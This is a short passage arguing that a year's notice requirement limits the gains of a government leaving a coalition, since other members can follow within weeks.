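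Requiring a year's notice can shorten the delay between one member's departure and another's. When one member gives notice, another can do the same within weeks, so the first benefits from a four-member coalition only for the few weeks between the two departures. A notice period is also easier to defend than a rule that dissolves the whole coalition, because each government only has to act in its own interest.
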